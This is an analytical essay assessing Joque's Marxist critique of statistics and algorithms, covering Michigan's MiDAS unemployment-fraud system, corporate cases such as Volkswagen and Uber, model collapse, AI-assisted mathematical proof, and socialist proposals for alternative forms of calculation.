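The courts describe no machine learning in the case that Joque says shaped the book. Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains how it worked. The program compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the program spread the money evenly over 13 weeks. For example, a woman might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight. The formula would credit her with $500 in every week, including the eight in which she earned nothing, so her honest claim would look false.

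MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. One of the listed answers was "I needed the money". The program's if-then rules treated that answer as intentional fraud, even if she had just denied giving false information on purpose. They also treated a failure to reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, as intentional fraud. Many people never saw the questions, because the agency used old addresses or posted the form to online accounts they no longer checked. The court noted that the program could not determine intent, which Michigan law requires for fraud. The agency billed Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

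Joque told Nobbs that the system falsely accused 34,000 people and cut them off from benefits. His number matches a count of cases in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and some people had more than one case. The state re-examined 40,195 of the computer's fraud findings and reversed 85 percent of them, or about 34,000. It also reversed 44 percent of another 22,589 cases that staff had handled after the computer raised them. An earlier review, covered in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), found errors in 93 percent of the cases it checked.

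Joque also told Baroncelli that the software was "flat out wrong". It was wrong about fraud, but the state said that most of those cleared had received money they were not entitled to, without meaning to cheat. The averaging formula accounted for 72 percent of one batch of 6,872 reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The system cost $47 million, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, not the couple of million that Joque remembered.

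Joque is wrong that claimants legally had "no way to appeal". A 2023 federal appeals court opinion, published as FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, lists five stages of review, from the agency itself up to the state courts, and claimants resolved 4,955 cases by appealing. But they had only 30 days to start an appeal, and many first heard of the accusation after the deadline, so for them Joque's description is close to the truth.

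People wrote MiDAS's rules and the program only applied them, so it is no evidence about probability. But it is very good evidence for objectification, the handing of human decisions to things. CSG, one of the contractors, recommended automation to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought such a finding too hard on claimants. The 44 percent figure also supports this. Staff who decided cases could use the same decision trees as the computer, so having a person decide did not restore human judgement.

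### Volkswagen, Uber and YouTube

Joque uses two corporate frauds to show that companies design software to make money at the expense of the truth. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that checked the steering, speed, running time and air pressure for signs of an official test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Uber's Greyball, which Muldoon dates to 2014–2017, hid rides from officials who might be gathering evidence against the company. Mike Isaac, who revealed it in the New York Times in 2017, described employees drawing a digital boundary around government offices and watching for people who kept opening the app there. They also checked whether a user's credit card came from a police credit union.

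Volkswagen's software followed fixed rules. Greyball involved some guesswork about who was an official, but by Isaac's account people assembled the clues, and it didn't need a program that learned from data. Both cases show the profit motive at work, as Joque says, but they show little about modern statistics, because a company can cheat a regulator with much simpler equipment. Volkswagen had already paid to settle a complaint in 1974 over temperature switches that turned off emissions controls.

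These companies needed accurate information themselves in order to deceive the government. Volkswagen had to detect reliably when a car was being tested, and Uber had to identify officials correctly. This fits Joque's account of how firms hoard information better than it fits his claim that profit has replaced truth as the aim.

Of the four cases, only YouTube clearly involves machine learning. Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described its recommendation system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). One neural network picked out a few hundred videos for each user, and a second ranked them by how long the user was likely to watch. The second used a form of logistic regression, which does not need a Bayesian prior. Here a company did choose a commercial measure and train a statistical model to maximise it, as the fourth step of the thesis requires.

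It is less certain that the result was the radicalisation Joque describes. In a 2023 study in Science Advances, Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans during 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful views about race and gender. Most of these viewers subscribed to such channels or followed links from other sites, and YouTube seldom recommended the videos to anyone else. However, the company had changed its recommendations in 2019, so data from 2020 cannot establish what happened before then. The study does show that a firm can alter the effects of such a system and still make money from it.

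### Enclosed data and spoiled data

Joque's discussion of Volkswagen and Uber is part of a larger argument about who controls information. He describes private control of it as the enclosure of the general intellect, a phrase that combines the fencing-off of common land with Marx's term for the knowledge a society shares. He told Nobbs that states once paid for much of the data people relied on, through censuses for example, while companies such as Amazon and Facebook now hold huge collections of their own. According to Schneiß, Joque sees a contradiction in this, because statistical methods work best on broad, public data, but firms have more reason to keep data private or fake them as the data become more profitable. He calls this the "capitalist calculation problem", reversing an old objection to socialism, that planners could never gather the information that market prices carry. Muldoon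 quotes him saying that corporations now fabricate economic conditions on a scale once associated with Soviet officials.

The comparison with land is imperfect. A farmer who loses a common field cannot graze sheep there, but copying a web page leaves the original in place. Schneiß himself notes that OpenAI trained its language models on text collected from the open internet. A company can enclose the finished model, but even that gives it only a short lead. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Developers who release a model do not necessarily release its training data, so Joque could still be right about the data. But secrecy gives these firms much less of an advantage than the word "enclosure" suggests.

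Joque also thinks capitalism is polluting the supply of text that language models learn from, because models produce text that goes online and later models train on it. He told Baroncelli about studies in which models trained on the output of earlier ones became incomprehensible. He saw a distinct risk that AI would get worse, as he believes Google's search results have.

The mechanism is real. Suppose one sentence in a hundred contains a certain rare word, and a model has learned that frequency exactly. If it writes 100 sentences, there is a 37 percent chance that none contains the word. In that case, a second model trained only on those sentences could not learn the word, and neither could any model trained only on the second model's output. In a 2024 Nature paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found this kind of loss in language models and called it model collapse. Rare cases disappeared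 first, and after several generations of models the text turned to nonsense.

Whether models collapse depends largely on what happens to the original data. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the old data with model-generated text in each generation and adding that text to the old data. The models did not collapse when the researchers kept the human text, and for a simple regression they proved that the error stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow. Developers have no reason to throw away their older text, and they can also filter what they add.

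The decline Joque feared has not happened to the leading models. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on an index combining many tests of ability, five points above the previous best. The web may still be filling up with poor machine-written text, which would be bad for readers, but this has not stopped the models from improving.

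### Profitable decisions and checkable proofs

Balagopalan, a mathematician, offers a sharper test of the claim that these systems serve value instead of truth by comparing business algorithms with mathematical proofs. She says a business algorithm succeeds if its decisions score well enough on some measure, often profit, and it hardly matters whether they are correct, whereas anyone can follow a proof and check the details. She quotes the computer scientist Richard Hamming, who used to say that computing was for "insight, not numbers", and agrees with Joque that information capitalism has no use for insight.

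When she wrote this in 2022, the two kinds of knowledge still seemed to belong to different institutions. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Runge (2026) writes in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* that AI systems now prove and validate results better than the best human mathematicians.

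A profit-seeking company therefore produced a system that found a true and checkable answer to a question of pure mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with any general opposition between value and truth. Joque can respond by pointing to why companies chose mathematics. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) explains that a Lean proof either passes the checker or fails, so developers can train a model on correct results without paying people to grade them. No such check exists for deciding who deserves a loan or a job. Somebody still has to choose the measure of success in those fields, and Balagopalan's description of business algorithms still applies.

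Balagopalan also doubted mechanised proof. She thought markets would help to decide which branches of mathematics flourished, since some are easier to mechanise than others, and that moving knowledge from a community of mathematicians into software might change what mathematics is. No one can read 17 million lines for insight. Runge expects publications to become mainly a way of helping people understand mathematics, while a machine keeps track of what has been proved. So the arrival of companies has not undermined mathematical truth, and her remaining worry is about understanding.

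### Language models, institutions and LessWrong

The proof also counts against Joque's description of language models. He suggested to Baroncelli, adding that he needed to think it through, that their output resembles what Marx called socially necessary labour time. In Marx's theory, the value of a piece of cloth depends on how long a weaver of average skill would need to make it, so a slow weaver's cloth is worth no more. Joque's idea is that a language model combines what many people have written into a kind of social average. This is a fair description of a model that has only learned to continue text. But developers now train models further by rewarding correct results, and a proof that had eluded everyone since 1859 is not an average of what people had already written.

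The comparison is more useful as a reminder that the models depend on other people's work. Nieto's *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication* develops a similar Marxist view in more detail. He counts unpaid writers, content moderators and data labellers among those whose labour goes into a model, and argues that private ownership turns their shared abilities into something that dominates them. Schneiß complains that Joque pays too little attention to this labour, and cites reports that OpenAI used Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour. In *The reified mind*, Horning goes further, saying that models generate no new meanings but enclose and sell existing ones. That claim is hard to maintain after the mathematics of 2026, though those results don't resolve the question of who gets paid.

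Joque worries most about the authority that institutions give to such systems. He told Baroncelli that the means of auditing and protesting their decisions are disappearing. The Michigan case supports much of this. Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs sued three contractors and nineteen agency staff. By 2023 only four plaintiffs were left, and the appeals court ruled that the two remaining supervisors were immune, because it was not clearly established in law that their forms and procedures were inadequate. The claims against two contractors were still pending. But other institutions did intervene, and the system could be stopped. Federal and state auditors criticised it, the agency ended its automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after an earlier lawsuit, and it later began refunding $20.8 million. The people it had accused waited years for this.

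Joque does not raise the possibility in either interview that an AI might pursue aims of its own, a common subject on LessWrong, the online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. He does mention the forum to Nobbs, saying that its members wanted to make Bayesian statistics part of an ideal of humanity, sometimes in "obscene and problematic ways". He gives no examples, so the charge is hard to assess. LessWrong does suit his argument in one respect, because many of its members take the careful bettor as a model for thinking in general, though no employer or lender makes them. But people who bet on their beliefs lose their stake when they are wrong, and Joque finds that kind of accountability missing in the institutions that use these systems.

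## The proposed alternative and its critics

Michigan's agency eventually stopped making automatic fraud findings, but Joque wants more than the removal of bad programs. He calls his alternative revolutionary mathematics, and its task, in a phrase Muldoon quotes, is to "fundamentally reconceptualize what we are computing and why". Lenders, for example, compute how likely an applicant is to repay. A revolutionary mathematician would ask why lenders' returns should determine who gets a house, and what a society could calculate instead.

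Joque accepts the existing theorems of mathematics. His "revolutionary mathematics" would replace current abstractions with others rather than do away with abstraction, and he told Nobbs that "another objectification is possible". Cartus, in Closed Form, called the aim "rather anemic", taking it to be little more than showing how statistics works and then making a reformist request to do objectification "in a more Marxist way". That last phrase is roughly accurate, but the aim isn't modest. In a passage that Taylor Hines quotes in Damage, Joque asks for kinds of exchange that would reject even the arrangement by which "one trades their work for the capacity to continue living".

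Joque thinks smaller changes fail because, as he and Cheney-Lippold argued in the 2018 outline, the usual forms of resistance, from demands for personal autonomy to encrypted communication, end up reinforcing the structures they oppose. On this view, critics who start from the finished results of the market never get outside it. The claim is sweeping when applied to encryption, which has protected strikers and dissidents, whatever its other effects.

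### Berkeley and the vanishing increment

Joque takes his model from the "infidel mathematician" whom Berkeley, an Anglican clergyman, addressed in his 1734 pamphlet *The Analyst*. This was probably the astronomer Edmond Halley, who had mocked Berkeley's defence of Christianity. Berkeley replied that mathematicians had mysteries of their own. Anyone who could "digest a second or third Fluxion", he wrote, had no reason to be squeamish about theology. "Fluxion" was Isaac Newton's term for the rate at which a quantity changes.

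A square whose side is x helps explain the dispute. Its area is x², and we want to know how fast the area grows as the side gets longer. If the side grows by a small amount o, the area grows by (x + o)² − x², which equals 2xo + o². Dividing by o gives the growth in area per unit of side, 2x + o. Newton's followers then let the increment vanish, which left 2x. For a side of 3 metres and an increment of 0.1 metres, the area grows by 0.61 square metres, a rate of 6.1. With an increment of 0.01 metres the rate is 6.01, and when the increment vanishes the method gives exactly 6.

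Berkeley objected that o is treated inconsistently, and wrote that such an argument "would not be allowed of in Divinity". The mathematician divides by o, which therefore cannot be zero, but then drops it from the result, which requires it to be zero. If o is zero from the start, neither the side nor the area grows, and the calculation stops at 0/0.

Berkeley accepted the answers: "I have no Controversy about your Conclusions, but only about your Logic". He tried to explain how bad logic produced them. In modern terms, a straight line that cuts the curve y = x² at x and again at x + o has a slope of 2x + o. Treating that line as the tangent makes the slope too large by o, and dropping o then reduces it by the same amount, so the two mistakes cancel.

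Berkeley wanted mathematicians to be humbler about religion. Joque sides with the "infidel mathematician" Berkeley was addressing, and wants people to "propose new mysteries that can build bridges", in another line that Hines quotes. Astronomers and engineers used calculus for generations before anyone gave it a justification that later mathematicians accepted. Joque concludes that people who want a different economic system need not wait for perfect foundations either.

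Mathematicians eventually found the foundations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Continuity and Infinitesimals* explains, in the nineteenth century they replaced infinitely small quantities with the more precise concept of a limit. To say that 2x + o has the limit 2x means that, for any margin of error, however small, 2x + o is within that margin of 2x whenever o is smaller than the margin. Since o never has to be zero, the contradiction disappears. In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson also found a rigorous way to use infinitely small quantities. Some versions of the early calculus may not have contained the contradiction at all. According to *Is mathematical history written by the victors?* (2013), Gottfried Leibniz, the calculus's other inventor, discarded the increment under a rule of his own rather than setting it to zero.

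Joque's analogy therefore holds only in part. Mathematicians did use the method well before they had a theory to justify it, but its mystery did not help them. The method succeeded because 2x + o approaches 2x as o shrinks to zero, and because its users could check some results against those of the ancient Greeks, who had found the tangent to a parabola by geometry.

Mathematicians did not want to keep the mystery either. Thomas Bayes published an anonymous defence of Newton's logic in 1736. According to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Works of Karl Marx, 1881*, Marx divided the history of calculus into mystical, rational and purely algebraic periods. In *Mathematical Manuscripts*, he called the old sleight of hand "unwittingly mathematically correct", because it removed only errors that an earlier sleight of hand had introduced. This is close to Berkeley's explanation, and in Marx's account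 the mystery was a stage that mathematicians passed through.

Joque's proposal differs from calculus in a more important way. The area of a square with side x grows at the rate 2x whatever anyone does, whereas on Joque's own account a price has force only because people act on it. Nobody could later prove that a new measure of value had been right all along. It would work if enough people used it, and that depends on who can persuade or compel them. Newton and Leibniz also had a method that already solved problems and needed a better justification, while Joque has reasons for wanting a new method but has not yet developed one.

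### Whether understanding helps

Hines accuses Joque of contradicting himself. Joque denies that people can free themselves from a system by seeing through it, yet he explains the mathematics beneath the algorithms at length and ends by hoping that people can invent better mathematics. Hines is reminded of Augustine, who compared himself to a sleeper who knows he should get up but keeps asking for a little longer. People who hate scrolling through social media keep doing it, and Hines doubts that a different algorithm would make it easier to stop, because he thinks the cause lies in their material circumstances.

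The charge of inconsistency is hasty. Someone can study statistical methods without believing that study alone will change them, and anyone who wants to replace them has to know how they work. Hines is more persuasive about power. Lenders can enforce a credit score because they control the money, and they could ignore a fairer score drawn up by a tenants' union.

Hines concludes that new mathematics will achieve nothing unless material conditions change. Joque agrees, and told Nobbs that "what really needs to change are the systems of political economy". Their positions are therefore closer than the review suggests, but Joque's answer makes mathematics a smaller part of his programme than political and economic change, despite the programme's name.

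### Ownership and organising

Muldoon, a political scientist, would start with ownership. In his book *Platform Socialism*, he proposes social ownership of digital assets by a range of bodies, including workers' cooperatives and services run by cities or states. He fears that Joque shifts the emphasis of radical politics from organising and forming coalitions to disputes about knowledge. He responds to Joque's doubts about a revolutionary subject by arguing that the left can give up the idea of a single, unified subject without being defeated.

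Muldoon also quotes Joque's reply that people who change only the owners will "only reproduce the logic we hope to escape". A credit union belongs to its members, but if it uses the same scores and cut-off as a bank, it will turn away the same applicants. Michigan is stronger evidence for Joque, since the agency that ran the fraud detector was already public and still billed innocent people for fraud. But Michigan also supports Muldoon, because the agency changed course after a lawsuit and criticism from auditors, and none of this required a new theory of value.

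Joque told Baroncelli that people have to both deal with the injustices these systems produce and rethink the value relations behind them. He said he was not entirely opposed to the idea of a revolutionary subject, but was more interested in "tinkering and playing with the social rules under which we exist".

That leaves open who would do the tinkering. Muldoon asks which organisations a revolutionary mathematician would join and what strategy they would follow. He finds no examples in the book, because Joque holds that people can fully trace such a revolution in thought only "after the fact". Muldoon calls this a retreat from Marx to Hegel, who held that people can truly know a new world only once it has taken shape. People who join a campaign need some idea of what to demand, even if historians may well have to wait for a full account.

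### What another objectification might look like

Süß, a political theorist, agrees that people need new abstractions but learned very little from the book about what form these could take. She asks what such abstractions might do for democracy. Her suggestions include giving people a part in creating data and giving them back control of healthcare, education and public transport. Balagopalan would begin by teaching arithmetic in primary schools as a set of useful abstractions.

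When Nobbs asked what would make another objectification possible, Joque replied, "That's a whole other book!" He added that people could not approach it rationally, and mentioned Derrida's idea of a democracy "to come", which may never arrive. He told Baroncelli more plainly that he would have been more concrete about the path forward if he had known exactly what it was. That admission is honest, but it falls short of the "road map for resistance" that Joque and Cheney-Lippold had promised.

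Medicine already has something like another objectification. American law forbids the sale of organs. Since 2002, the national transplant system has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a score that uses blood tests to estimate their risk of dying within three months. Like a credit score, this statistical prediction puts very different people on one scale, but it directs a scarce good to those in the greatest danger instead of those most likely to pay.

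The example also fits Joque's warning to Baroncelli that existing tools can serve emancipatory ends but with "no guarantee" of success, because capitalism tends to absorb such projects. A transplant centre normally checks that patients have insurance or another way to pay before they can join the waiting list.

Beer fears that another order based on calculation might feel much the same as the present one, whatever values its designers profess. The liver score gives him some support. A sympathetic doctor cannot simply overrule the score of a patient far down the list, who is in much the same position as the passenger at the airline desk. The formula also underrated the danger to many women for years. It relied on creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function that tends to be lower in people with less muscle, and a revised formula added points for women only in 2023. But Joque never promised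 a life without such numbers, and a patient who gets a liver because of need has good reason to care that it wasn't allocated by wealth.

Beer complains that mathematics and capitalism are only thinly connected. Joque could reply with a distinction he drew for Baroncelli between an internal connection, the Dutch book, and an external one, which companies and governments create by repeatedly tying these systems back to ways of making money. The external connection has much better evidence and makes Joque's remedy more practicable. If the profit motive comes from the institutions that use the mathematics, people can give the same mathematics another purpose, as the transplant system did, without first replacing its foundations. Beer is more pessimistic and suspects that the moment for separating computation from capitalism has probably passed.

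Other socialists have been more specific about institutions. In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, discusses a scheme proposed by Aaron Benanav. Benanav wants an economy that pursues several goals at once, such as ecological sustainability, good work and free time, without reducing them to a single index like profit. It would have two kinds of money. People would receive credits that they could spend but not trade, while firms would receive points that they could use only for production and investment. Democratically governed boards would distribute the points among projects. This comes close to the new forms of exchange Joque asks for, since a firm's owners could not turn its points into a private fortune.

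Morozov objects that Benanav still treats technology as a neutral tool for carrying out decisions made elsewhere. A company that gives a language model a conversational interface, for instance, has already chosen to encourage certain uses and attachments. People's values also change as they use the model, so a board cannot settle all the criteria beforehand. Morozov does not mention Joque, but his argument supports Joque's view that changing ownership is not enough.

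Morozov proposes many experiments as an alternative. A city might maintain open models trained on public documents and use them in schools and clinics under rules that residents set. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages. Each group could keep, change or abandon what it had made. These experiments could be practical examples of Joque's "tinkering", and they offer one answer to Süß's point about democracy.

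Morozov's proposal would still need boards like Benanav's. He wants the experiments to happen "at scale, with real resources", so someone would have to decide which projects got the computers and electricity. If there were more applicants than machines, the boards would need a way to compare a clinic's model with an archive of endangered languages. Morozov's test of whether a project enlarges what people can do would not determine how much each should get.
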